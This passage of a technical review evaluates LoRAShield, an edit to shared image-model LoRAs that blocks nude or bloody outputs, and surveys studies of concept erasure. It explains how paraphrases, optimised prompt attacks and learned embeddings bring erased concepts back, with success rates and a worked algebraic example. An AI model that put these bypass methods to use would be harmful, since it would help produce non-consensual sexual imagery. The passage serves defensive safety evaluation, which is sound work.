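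This is a lenient standard, since a new seed usually gives an entirely different composition. Chen and colleagues also say that the edit changed the images less than new seeds did when measured by FID, which compares whole sets of pictures. This is true in nine settings, but not for the Cat LoRA on any of the three base models. Chen and colleagues give no separate results for harmless prompts close to the target concept, such as beach scenes, where a broad redirection should do the most damage.

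### Adversarial prompts made for other systems

To test the edit against people trying to get around it, Chen and colleagues collected five sets of prompts:

- 200 prompts published with SneakyPrompt, which searches for wordings that get past a filter;
- the published prompts from MMA-Diffusion, which computes text that deceives a prompt filter but stays close in meaning to the target concept;
- 931 sexual prompts from the I2P collection;
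- 30 handwritten prompts describing sexual and bloody content, from a set called Unsafe;
- 28 nudity prompts published with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack designed to bring back concepts that an edit has erased.

The test used the 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper, with "nude" as the target concept and one picture generated per prompt. The results appear only in a bar chart of nudity and CLIP scores. The paper's text describes the nudity score as much lower for the edited LoRA than for the unedited one, but gives no figures or attack success rate.

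All five sets are static attacks. Chen and colleagues say they used SneakyPrompt's published output because its search takes a long time to run. But their threat model assumes an attacker who is willing to adapt, and they introduce this experiment as a simulation of users who repeatedly refine their prompts.

Many of the test prompts were also designed to get past a filter, which someone running a downloaded LoRA at home doesn't have. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion disguise a request so that a filter won't recognise it. The disguise might still help against an edited LoRA by moving the text embedding away from the region that the edit covers, but nobody selected these prompts for that. Of the five sources, only UnlearnDiffAtk was built to defeat edited weights, and its 28 prompts were optimised for other edited models.

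I2P is a set of real-world prompts, not an attack. *Safe Latent Diffusion* collected them to measure how often ordinary image models produce inappropriate pictures. Many of the prompts are weak. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced only 646 detections of nude body parts across all 4,703 prompts. I2P has 931 sexual prompts, so at least 285 of them produced no detections, even if every detection came from a different one. The unedited 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper may produce nudity more readily, but a prompt that produces none before the edit can't show that the edit blocked it.

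The bar chart therefore supports only the claim that prompts copied unchanged from the internet produce much less nudity with this edited LoRA than with the original. That has some practical value, since many would-be abusers will only copy and paste. But the chart gives little indication of what would happen if someone ran any of these searches on the edited file itself.

### Do the robustness components do anything?

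Chen and colleagues credit two parts of the method with extending the block beyond the exact word: the weight perturbation, and the synonyms and antonyms from a language model. They tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It again used the 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper:

| Weight perturbation | Synonyms and antonyms | CLIP score | Nudity score |
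|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 14.60 | 0.02 |
| no | yes | 14.55 | 0.00 |
| yes | no | 14.53 | 0.00 |
| yes | yes | 14.20 | 0.00 |

The edit with neither component already has a CLIP score of 0.02, so there was almost nothing left to improve, although the paper presents the table as validation of its design. This score is for prompts that contain the erased word. The two components should matter least on these prompts, because their purpose is to handle other wordings.

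The full method's scores also differ between tests of the same LoRA and base model. In the ablation it scores 14.20 on the CLIP score and 0.00 on nudity. In the main results, the merging test and the test of settings, it scores 15.53 and 0.02. By the second pair of figures, it does no better than the stripped-down edit on nudity and worse on the CLIP score. The two CLIP scores differ by 1.33 points, more than three times the spread in the ablation. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

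Variation between runs might explain the ablation result. With four other language models as the source of synonyms and antonyms, the CLIP score ranged from 13.23 to 15.52, so the choice of word list seems to shift the score by more than the effect the ablation was meant to detect.

Their test of settings offers slightly better evidence that the synonyms help. As the number of synonyms rose from 5 to 20, the CLIP score fell steadily from 15.53 to 13.30, and the nudity score fell from 0.02 to 0.01. When Chen and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation, τ, over an eightfold range, the nudity score stayed between 0.02 and 0.03 with no clear trend. This fits the derivation in the previous section, which gave little reason to expect the perturbation to cover paraphrases. It isn't strong confirmation, because a test on openly worded prompts would probably miss any benefit. A more informative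 ablation would use prompts that defeat the stripped-down edit at least sometimes, and then check whether either component stops them.

### Adding other LoRAs and turning the edit down

A downloader can also attack the edit without changing the prompt, by loading a second LoRA. Chen and colleagues combined the 3DM LoRA with five popular files from Civitai, one at a time and each at full strength:

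| Added LoRA | Nudity, unedited 3DM | Nudity, edited 3DM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| clothing adjuster | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| painted backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| traditional Chinese clothing | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| shirt-tugging pose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| celebrity portrait | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The edited score never exceeds 0.08, but this is weak evidence that the edit holds, because the middle column shows that four of the five additions suppress nudity by themselves. Two of them lower the score to 0.06 without the edit. A LoRA that dresses people in traditional robes would be expected to produce few nudes, so an attacker would have no reason to choose it.

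The clothing adjuster is the only addition that helps the attacker, because at full strength it removes clothes from drawn figures. It raised the edited score from 0.02 to 0.08, still far below the unedited combination's 0.70, so the edit held up reasonably well against the one relevant file. Chen and colleagues did not try a LoRA trained specifically on explicit pictures, which would be the obvious choice for someone trying to restore what the edit removed.

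They also lowered the merging ratio from 1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. They report that the nudity score fluctuated slightly but stayed low at every ratio of 0.4 or higher. This is better than the simple linear example in the previous section suggests. Apparently, partly restoring a direction is often not enough for the later layers to generate a nude body, at least with this LoRA and ordinary prompts. Nobody has tested a lower ratio together with adversarial prompts, although a downloader could easily use both.

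Below a ratio of 0.4, the defence depends on the LoRA's own effect being too faint to be useful. An experiment on a rendering style can't show at what ratio a face stops being recognisable.

### Raising the cost of misuse

Chen and colleagues aim to make attacks difficult enough to render "casual or large-scale misuse impractical". They compare this to language models, whose developers keep improving safeguards even though nobody can rule out every new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

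Their results support the claim about casual misuse, since a person who openly asks for a blocked picture will usually fail to get one. They did not measure how many prompts or hours of computing a successful attack takes. They acknowledge retraining as a limitation, and it also limits how much work an edit can add for an attacker. Even an edit that withstood every prompt would add only modestly to the work of someone able to train a new LoRA on the edited LoRA's pictures.

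### Newer models and independent tests

All three base models in the main evaluation belong to the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. For the version adapted to Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues report CLIP scores between 10.43 and 14.33 on prompts with the erased word. They give no scores for the unedited LoRAs, so these figures can't show how much the edit removed. They also report no nudity scores. Results on Stable Diffusion 3 matter because, according to Ziv and Sharif, edits like UCE have to go into a different part of these newer models, the layers that first process the text.

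As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of these tests. Most other research on LoRAs and erasure has a different purpose. For example, *Gaussian Core LoRA* and *DyME* (2025) use LoRAs to erase concepts from a base model and don't edit the LoRAs that people share.

The one close relative is a method called Base-Anchored Filtering, which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, designed to stop a shared LoRA from reproducing its training pictures. Like *LoRAShield*, it needs only the LoRA file and the base model. It splits ΔW into rank-one components and gives each an anchoring score:

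a_i = ‖P_L u_i‖² · ‖P_R v_i‖²

Here v_i is the input direction of component i and u_i is its output direction. P_R and P_L project these onto the K strongest directions of the base model's weight matrix. A score of 1 means the component lies entirely within those directions. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a random component would score K²/(mn) on average. The stricter version of the method deletes every component that scores below this average.

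Yu and colleagues trained portrait LoRAs on sets in which 50 pictures each appeared 50 times, so that the LoRAs would memorise them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the filter cut the similarity between generated pictures and the memorised originals from 0.93 to 0.44 without lowering a visual quality score. On the larger SDXL model, the similarity fell only from 0.84 to 0.67. They also filtered 20 public LoRAs from Civitai, and ten raters judged the filter better than four alternatives at suppressing copies for all 20.

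These results show that a platform can remove something from a finished LoRA without its training data, but they are weak evidence that such an edit can block nudity. Yu and colleagues report no tests with adversarial prompts. Deleting some of the LoRA's components can destroy memorised pictures because the LoRA itself stores them. The ability to draw a nude body comes from the base model, and there is no particular reason to expect a filter that keeps the components most in line with the base model to interfere with it.

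## Does a block on one wording cover paraphrases?

Erasing a concept by name from an image model usually makes paraphrases less effective too, but many still work. In the clearest test so far, six edits cut the success rate of plain prompts from 99 percent to between 0.4 and 22 percent, while paraphrases still succeeded 10 to 63 percent of the time.

The tests in this section all used edits to whole image models, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4. For edited LoRAs, the only evidence is the CLIP scores that Chen and colleagues reported for prompts without the erased word, and those don't measure how many pictures still contained the target concept. Whole-model edits are a reasonable guide to edited LoRAs, because an edited LoRA loaded at full strength combines with the base model into one set of cross-attention weights, and UCE changes those same weights. *LoRAShield* builds five synonyms into its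 edit, so it may cover more wordings than an edit based on a single name.

### Why another wording can escape the edit

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Texts that fit similar images tend to get similar embeddings, but this training does not guarantee that every description of a nude person falls in one small region of the embedding space.

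Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Semantic Surgery* that the encoder's self-attention layers can spread a concept's meaning over the whole prompt, leaving traces of it in the vectors of unrelated words. If a prompt describes a wounded man in a torn shirt, the vector for "shirt" may carry some of the meaning of "wounded", and an edit aimed at "bloody" may not remove it. Longer prompts have more words that can hold such traces, but the studies below don't break down their main results by prompt length.

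Sometimes the image network adds a concept that is absent from the text embedding. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a prompt about a road leads the model to draw trees. The same thing happens with nudity. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which the prompt "model, an oil painting" produced a nude about 13 percent of the time. Redirecting the word "nude" may do little to weaken the association between that prompt and nudity.

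### Concepts with several clusters

Broad concepts pose a further problem, since one fixed edit has to average over their separate clusters. *Gaussian Core LoRA*, the work on LoRAs that erase such concepts, includes a calculation of what this averaging costs. Suppose each prompt has an ideal correction C*, and the loss grows with the squared distance between that ideal and the correction actually applied. The best fixed correction is then the average of all the ideals, and the remaining loss has two parts:

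E‖C* − E[C* | M]‖² + E‖E[C* | M] − E[C*]‖²

Here E is an average over prompts, and M is the cluster a prompt belongs to. The first part comes from differences within clusters and the second from differences between them. If two clusters of equal size need corrections of +1 and −1, the average correction is zero, so the best fixed edit corrects neither cluster.

To look for such clusters, the researchers built 1,000 prompts per concept by combining subjects, descriptions and sentence templates. They averaged the word vectors in each prompt, compressed the averages, and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them. They chose the number of clusters using a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. This gave three for hate and harassment, five for violence, and four each for sexual content, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity. These numbers may partly reflect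 the templates and word lists, and prompts that people write themselves could group differently.

The researchers also checked whether the clusters matter for editing. For each prompt, they computed the change to the LoRA weights that would best reduce the training loss, then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 between clusters for violence, and 0.24 and 0.12 for sexual content. The best changes are therefore more similar within a cluster than between clusters, but even within a cluster they mostly differ.

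Their remedy is to place a small matrix C(z) between the LoRA's two factors and recompute it for each prompt, where z is the prompt's compressed embedding:

ΔW(z) = g(z) · B C(z) A

The gate g(z) is close to zero for prompts far from every cluster. In a test on 400 pictures per concept, a fixed LoRA reduced the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe from 55.0 to 4.8 percent for sexual content and from 39.5 to 15.3 percent for violence. A LoRA that adapts to the prompt reduced these shares to 0.0 and 5.5 percent. The fixed LoRA did worst on violence, the concept with the most clusters, as the theory predicts. But the adaptive version also has more trainable parts, which may explain some of its advantage.

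*LoRAShield* publishes the edited LoRA as a fixed ΔW. An adaptive edit would need extra code to compute C(z) for each prompt, and someone running the model at home could remove that code. A fixed edit for "bloody" applies the same compromise to wounds, battle scenes and everything else that involves blood.

### Synonyms of ordinary objects

Synonyms are the easiest rewordings to test. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested erasure on ten easily recognised object classes, such as churches and garbage trucks. They ran each method four times, erasing five classes at once and trying to preserve the other five. They collected synonyms from ChatGPT, online dictionaries and image searches, and kept a synonym only if an image classifier ranked the right class in its top five for more than half of the images the unedited model generated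 from it.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the class:

| Edit | Erased class by name, first guess | Erased class by synonym, first guess | Erased class by synonym, top five | Preserved classes by name, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 | 78.0 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 23.4 |
| MACE | 0.7 | 1.9 | 15.3 | 47.4 |
| ESD | 4.5 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 41.2 |
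| Concept Ablation | 1.6 | 15.9 | 32.6 | 44.2 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 1.9 | 21.2 | 37.7 | 73.6 |

MACE combines a formula like UCE's with a small LoRA for each erased concept. Concept Ablation retrains the model to treat the target like an anchor. Adaptive Guided Erasure, Bui and colleagues' own method, searches for an anchor closely related to the target.

The first row, for the unedited model, is the baseline for the others. The classifier's top prediction was correct for 78 percent of pictures made from the original names but only 58.5 percent of those made from synonyms. If a synonym didn't work before the edit, we can't attribute its failure afterwards to the edit. "Cassette deck" is an extreme example. The classifier's top prediction for the unedited model's pictures was never "cassette player", so this synonym would appear perfectly blocked even without an edit. The pictures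 were mostly fine, since "cassette player" was among the top five predictions for 95 percent of them. Some of the listed synonyms aren't synonyms. For example, a Welsh springer spaniel is a different breed from an English springer.

Comparing each rate with its own starting point is fairer. Concept Ablation left about 2 percent of the original recognition rate for names and 27 percent for synonyms. Adaptive Guided Erasure left about 2 and 36 percent, respectively. With both methods, a test on names alone would have missed most of what remained.

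UCE blocked synonyms almost completely, but it also damaged classes it was supposed to preserve. The classifier recognised only 23.4 percent of the edited model's pictures of those classes (last column). An edit that damages the model this badly will block synonyms along with nearly everything else.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

Xiong and colleagues used a tougher test, taken from the evaluation of an erasure method called Receler. They erased each of ten classes, such as airplane, bird and cat, from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The plain prompts followed the pattern "A photo of" plus the class name. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane. An object detector then checked the pictures for the erased class, with these average results in percent:

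| Edit | Plain prompts | Paraphrases | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| ESD, cross-attention | 22.2 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| ESD, other layers | 12.5 | 39.4 | 81.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.3 | 47.6 | 85.5 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 28.2 | 85.5 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 13.8 | 79.1 |
| Receler | 2.5 | 10.0 | 81.6 |

The paraphrases worked 87.2 percent of the time on the unedited model, so weak prompts explain little of the drop after editing. All six edits blocked paraphrases less well than they blocked plain prompts. With UCE, the method in the table most closely related to *LoRAShield*, paraphrases still worked about a third as often as on the unedited model.

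Paraphrases got past the cross-attention version of ESD much more often than past the other version, which is consistent with cross-attention layers depending on the prompt's wording. But UCE also edits cross-attention and blocked paraphrases better than either version, so the choice of layers explains only part of the difference.

Success rates vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With Concept Ablation, no plain prompt for a bird succeeded, but 82 percent of the paraphrases did. With UCE, paraphrases succeeded 6 percent of the time for cats, 54 percent for automobiles and 62 percent for birds. Birds come in many recognisable kinds, and a paraphrase can name one of them. We can't tell from an experiment on objects whether paraphrases of "nude" and "bloody" would succeed as rarely as those for cats or as often as those for birds.

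Xiong and colleagues' own method allowed only 2 percent of paraphrases through. It estimates how strongly the prompt expresses the target concept, then subtracts that concept from the text embedding without changing the model's weights. In this test, it also used an image detector to catch failures and regenerate those images. The result suggests that a system can recognise many paraphrases at run time, but it has the same weakness as any other filter on a downloaded model.

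These tests were in English. The closest they came to another language was *Cyprinus tinca*, the Latin name for the tench (a fish), which Bui and colleagues included among their synonyms. A test in other languages would need the same check on the unedited model, since a German prompt might fail only because the encoder handles German poorly.

### Prompts that only imply the concept

The paraphrases above still describe the object fairly directly. Fuchi and Takagi went further and asked GPT-4o for prompts that evoke a concept without naming it. One prompt for Van Gogh's style describes a lone oak reaching into a swirling starry night. They looked for prompts that produced the concept in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which guards against the weak-synonym problem. They then tested these prompts on 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts.

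Each picture from the edited model scores zero if both a captioning model and a separate detector find the erased concept in it. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the unedited model's picture, so a higher score is better. Average scores for the 11 methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.58 for artists' styles, with UCE at 0.33, and from 0.48 to 0.75 for celebrities.

These scores are lower bounds on the success rate, because even a successful edit changes the picture and so scores below 1. A UCE average of 0.33 means that at least a third of the pictures avoided the style. The low scores for styles fit Fuchi and Takagi's conclusion that most of these methods are vulnerable to rephrasing. However, some of their prompts come close to naming a famous painting, which may be an unusually easy way to bring a style back.

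For nudity and violence, researchers usually use I2P, which Chen and colleagues also drew on. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of its prompts don't name what makes the resulting image objectionable.

Xiong and colleagues ran all 4,703 prompts through models edited to remove nudity and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. Excluding feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, NudeNet found 321 exposed parts in the unedited model's images. It found 152 with the cross-attention version of ESD, 66 with Concept Ablation, 43 with UCE, 37 with Receler, 36 with MACE, and 21 with the other version of ESD. The difference between the two ESD versions supports Gandikota and colleagues' advice to edit layers outside cross-attention for nudity.

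Bui and colleagues report that with UCE, 3.4 percent of pictures from the same prompts showed an exposed body part, at a detector threshold of 0.5. The share is low partly because the total includes the many I2P prompts that produce no nudity even without an edit.

Results for the other I2P groups show that blocking the name of a broad category may cover few of the prompts in it. In the *Gaussian Core LoRA* experiments, cross-attention ESD lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 39.5 to 6.8 percent for violence but only from 19.8 to 16.3 percent for illegal activity. Prompts for a burglary and a drug deal may have little in common with each other or with a general label for both. MACE lowered the share for illegal activity to 6.0 percent, so the category can be blocked more effectively.

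### Harmless concepts that get blocked too

An edit can also spread to things that nobody asked it to remove. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested both errors together. For example, they erased "cat", then asked for the same animal with words such as "kitten" and "tabby", and for harmless lookalikes such as tigers and cheetahs. They used more than ten prompts per concept, of varying length and detail, and ten seeds per prompt. CLIP judged whether each picture showed the requested thing. The averages for ten objects, in percent, were:

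| Edit | Erased name | Synonyms and paraphrases | Similar harmless concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

After UCE erased an object, more than two thirds of the pictures it generated from synonyms and paraphrases still showed that object, though UCE barely affected the lookalikes. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts as AdvUnlearn does, blocked far more of these pictures but lost almost 20 points on harmless concepts.

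An edit can miss paraphrases of what it is meant to block and also damage requests it should leave alone. When Amara and colleagues erased artists' styles with Receler, recognition fell from 80.7 to 45.3 percent for rewordings of the erased style. It fell further, from 69.0 to 22.8 percent, for similar artists who should have been unaffected.

UCE's success rate on other wordings also varied widely between studies, from 0.2 percent for Bui and colleagues to 28.2 percent for Xiong and colleagues and 68.3 percent for Amara and colleagues. This is probably partly because Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once and badly damaged the model. The studies also used different concepts, prompts and detectors. None of these numbers can be applied directly to *LoRAShield*.

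Tests on ordinary pictures often miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. With ten of their 11 methods, Fuchi and Takagi found little change in image quality on general photo captions or in how well pictures matched their prompts. The exception, SDD, had the best score on implicit prompts for styles but the lowest possible score for image quality on unrelated prompts. Bui and colleagues explain why general captions reveal so little. In their tests, erasing one concept strongly affected only those close to it. Erasing "English springer" reduced the model's ability to draw other dogs but left most vehicles, buildings and instruments unaffected.

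### What a wider block costs

How far an edit reaches depends on the anchor, the concept to which the erased one is redirected. Bui and colleagues found that, among the anchors that still erased the concept, a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel, did the least damage to other concepts. A synonym left too much of the concept in place. In one run, their method selected "chapel" and "shrine" from a list written by ChatGPT as anchors for erasing "church". With anchors from such lists, the classifier still ranked the erased class among its top five guesses for 58 percent of pictures, even when the prompt used the original name.

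Explicitly preserving related concepts can weaken the block on the erased one. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. Erasing several wordings of a concept together removed it more thoroughly than erasing one name, and left fewer visible flaws in pictures of related things. This is encouraging for *LoRAShield*'s use of synonyms, although Amara and colleagues give no success rates for paraphrases in that comparison.

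Adding clusters eventually stops helping. For violence, *Gaussian Core LoRA* reports unsafe pictures 7.8 percent of the time with three clusters, 5.5 percent with five and 5.8 percent with seven. The FID of ordinary pictures, where higher is worse, rose from 21.8 to 23.2 to 25.1, so going from five clusters to seven made ordinary pictures worse without blocking more unsafe ones.

A LoRA edit made from a word and a short list of synonyms will probably block those words and many close substitutes. It is much less likely to block a prompt for a scene that suggests the target concept without naming it. However, the owner of a portrait LoRA can accept a wider block than the developer of a general image model, because the side effects are limited to pictures made with her LoRA. If the edit also spoils beach pictures, she may gladly accept that to make nude pictures of herself harder to produce.

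## Does a block survive prompts optimised against the edited model?

Most edits that only redirect words do not survive prompts optimised against the edited model. When an attacker uses the edited model to guide a search for prompts, the erased concept returns several times as often as with plain prompts. Searching over embeddings instead of words can bring it back almost as often as before the edit. Edits hardened by attacking the model during editing hold up much better, but they usually make other pictures somewhat worse. All the measurements below come from edits to whole image models.

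### What the attacks search for

An optimised attack needs an objective, which is a number that falls as the model gets closer to producing the target concept. The attacker's software keeps changing the input to push that number down. The best-known attacks differ in what the attacker needs and in what the search may change:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the search changes |
|---|---|---|
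| SneakyPrompt | pictures from a running model | words |
| Ring-A-Bell | the text encoder | tokens |
| MMA-Diffusion | the text encoder and its gradients | tokens |
| P4D | the weights of the edited and original models | tokens |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | the edited model's weights and a reference picture | tokens |
| Textual inversion | the edited model's weights and reference pictures | a continuous embedding |

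Tokens are the words and word fragments in the text encoder's fixed vocabulary. SneakyPrompt searches for wording that passes a filter and still produces a picture close to the original request. Ring-A-Bell compares the embeddings of prompts with and without a concept to find a direction for that concept. It adds the direction to the embedding of another prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm (repeated mutation and selection) to find tokens whose embedding is close to the sum. MMA-Diffusion's text attack uses gradients to find tokens whose embedding is close to that of an openly worded request. Neither Ring-A-Bell nor MMA-Diffusion's text attack uses the denoising network, the part that most edits change.

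P4D does use that network. As Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, describe it, P4D adjusts the prompt until the edited model's noise predictions match those of the original model. UnlearnDiffAtk can do without the original model. According to Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, it takes one picture that shows the concept, adds noise ε to it, and looks for tokens c′ that help the edited model θ̂ to predict that noise:

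min over c′ of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ̂(z_t, t, c′)‖²

A prompt that makes these predictions accurate should also steer the model towards similar pictures.

Textual inversion minimises the same error but does not have to produce tokens. It inserts one new embedding into an ordinary prompt and lets every number in that embedding vary freely. People use it to teach a model a new object from a few pictures, and it was not designed as an attack.

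### Seven edits under attack

Lu and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion against their seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over all 13 concepts. The last column covers unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Edit | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
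|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE and STEREO are edits hardened against adversarial prompts.

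With plain prompts, the classifier recognised the targeted concepts in 0 to 4.4 percent of pictures, depending on which of the seven edits was used. With embeddings learned by textual inversion, the range rose to 0.6 to 71.2 percent. UCE had the highest rate, close to the unedited model's 78.0 percent, so textual inversion undid nearly all of its effect. The edits that resisted textual inversion best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

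These averages may understate the risk for nudity. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE on 67.6 percent of nudity prompts and 96 percent of Van Gogh prompts. Against ESD, it succeeded on 60.6 percent of nudity prompts and 36 percent of Van Gogh prompts. They used different detectors from Lu and colleagues, but the gap between their nudity results and these averages is large enough that results for churches and golf balls are a poor guide to nudity.

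### What an embedding can do that words cannot

A typed prompt can only produce embeddings that the text encoder outputs for real tokens, but someone who computes an embedding directly can use any vector, including multiples and differences that match no phrase.

The three-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let e₂ again stand for "nude" and e₁ for "clothed". Suppose the edit is slightly incomplete, so that a layer M leaves e₁ unchanged but turns e₂ into 0.8e₁ + 0.2e₂. In the earlier example of an edited LoRA, this is the output at a merging ratio of 0.8. The plain prompt now gives a mostly "clothed" response. But take the vector 5e₂ − 4e₁:

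M(5e₂ − 4e₁) = 5(0.8e₁ + 0.2e₂) − 4e₁ = e₂

If the input is five times the vector for "nude" minus four times the vector for "clothed", the edited layer returns its full original response to "nude". No English phrase corresponds to that input, but a gradient search can find it. A trace of the concept too weak for a typed prompt to recover may therefore be enough for an optimised one.

A real model is harder to exploit than this layer because the same embedding has to work in every cross-attention layer at once, and a very long vector may push the network into a range where it produces no recognisable image. Even so, textual inversion succeeded against UCE more than twice as often as UnlearnDiffAtk did.

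### When an embedding attack is a fair test

An embedding attack is a fair test of an edited LoRA, because anyone who downloads a LoRA has white-box access to it and ordinary software can load learned embeddings. Weng and colleagues describe white-box access as rarely realistic, which is reasonable for a company's online service that accepts only text.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much access to the edited model adds. They erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, then used an object detector to check whether the classes came back. The figures are percentages of pictures:

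| Edit | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Embedding learned on the unedited model | Embedding learned on the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 | 41.2 | 91.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 90.4 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 56.0 |

The plain-prompt rates are much higher than those Xiong and colleagues found with UCE and Receler, perhaps because the detectors or the edits had different settings. The changes within each row are more informative than the rates.

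The search that produced the Ring-A-Bell prompts, which Weng and colleagues call adversarial, never used the edited model, so the prompts are a static attack. They still more than doubled ESD's rate and doubled UCE's, but left Receler's unchanged. Embeddings learned on the Receler model itself brought the concept back in 56 percent of pictures, so testing with the static prompts alone would have made Receler look immune to optimised inputs.

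An embedding attack can be strong without access to the edited model. Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the reference pictures, then learned embeddings on the unedited model. These embeddings raised the rate to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE, but barely changed it for Receler.

An embedding learned from a picture of an airplane may itself carry the airplane into the model, in which case the airplane's return would reveal little about the edit. But Lu and colleagues found that textual inversion recovered the concept in only 0.6 percent of pictures after gradient ascent, which is evidence that an embedding can't supply a concept by itself regardless of the edit. This evidence is limited because gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing other things.

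The objection is stronger against another of Weng and colleagues' tests, which ran the denoising process backwards from a picture to get starting noise that would reproduce it. With this noise and an empty prompt, the erased object returned in more than 92 percent of pictures from all three edited models, so the models could clearly still draw it. But the attacker had to supply a picture of the object, and the noise already contained most of that picture. For a LoRA, the more worrying attack starts with a picture of someone else's body and ends with a new picture that has the owner's face.

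### Hardening an edit by attacking it

If a search can find inputs that defeat an edit, the editor can run the same search first. Receler, RECE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn all build on this idea. The editor erases the concept, searches for a prompt or embedding that brings it back, and edits the model again to block that input as well. Most versions repeat the search and the edit several times. In general form, the aim is

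min over θ̂ of [ max over e of L_erase(θ̂, e) + λ · L_keep(θ̂) ]

L_erase measures how well the concept survives when the input is e, L_keep measures damage to everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two. *LoRAShield* perturbs the weights instead of running this search.

In the example above, the search finds 5e₂ − 4e₁. The editor then requires M to send that vector to e₁ while leaving e₁ unchanged:

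5Me₂ − 4e₁ = e₁

This gives Me₂ = e₁, which removes the remaining trace of "nude". The editor learned from the attack exactly where the first edit fell short.

The four methods change different parts of the model. RECE edits cross-attention, as UCE does, and is fast because it uses formulas for both the search and the new edit. Receler adds small modules and trains them against adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, and STEREO gathers adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes the model against them.

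RECE, a version that takes little compute, gives useful but limited protection. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 7.2 percent, from 26.8 percent with UCE, and recognition of unrelated concepts fell by only 3.3 points. Textual inversion still worked 58.2 percent of the time. RECE evidently blocked many attacks that use typed tokens, but far fewer that optimise an embedding directly.

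STEREO reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 3.7 percent and of textual inversion to 6.3 percent. However, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8 percent of the STEREO-edited model's pictures, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE. STEREO also did not remove the concept completely. When the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO-edited model ran the rest, the erased concept appeared in 21.2 percent of pictures.

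The damage to harmless images probably comes in part from overlap between the attacker's inputs and ordinary prompts, such as those for beach pictures. Each new round of editing can block more of the directions they share. In an example from Ahn and Jung, AdvUnlearn left out the bathroom that a harmless prompt had asked for.

The side effects of hardening vary a good deal, however. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time. With RECE, the hardened edit, a classifier never recognised the erased class, and its accuracy on related classes averaged 67.5 percent. With UCE, the classifier still recognised the erased class in two of the four cases, and its accuracy on related classes averaged 56.4 percent. RECE therefore did better on both measures, although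 these tests used no prompt attack.

### Two recent claims of near-complete robustness

Ahn and Jung's method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), has one of the lowest published attack success rates. It retrains the text encoder so that unsafe prompts land near safe ones. For each unsafe prompt, the editor finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, s*, and subtracts some of the "nudity" direction n from it:

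t = s* − λ · n/‖n‖

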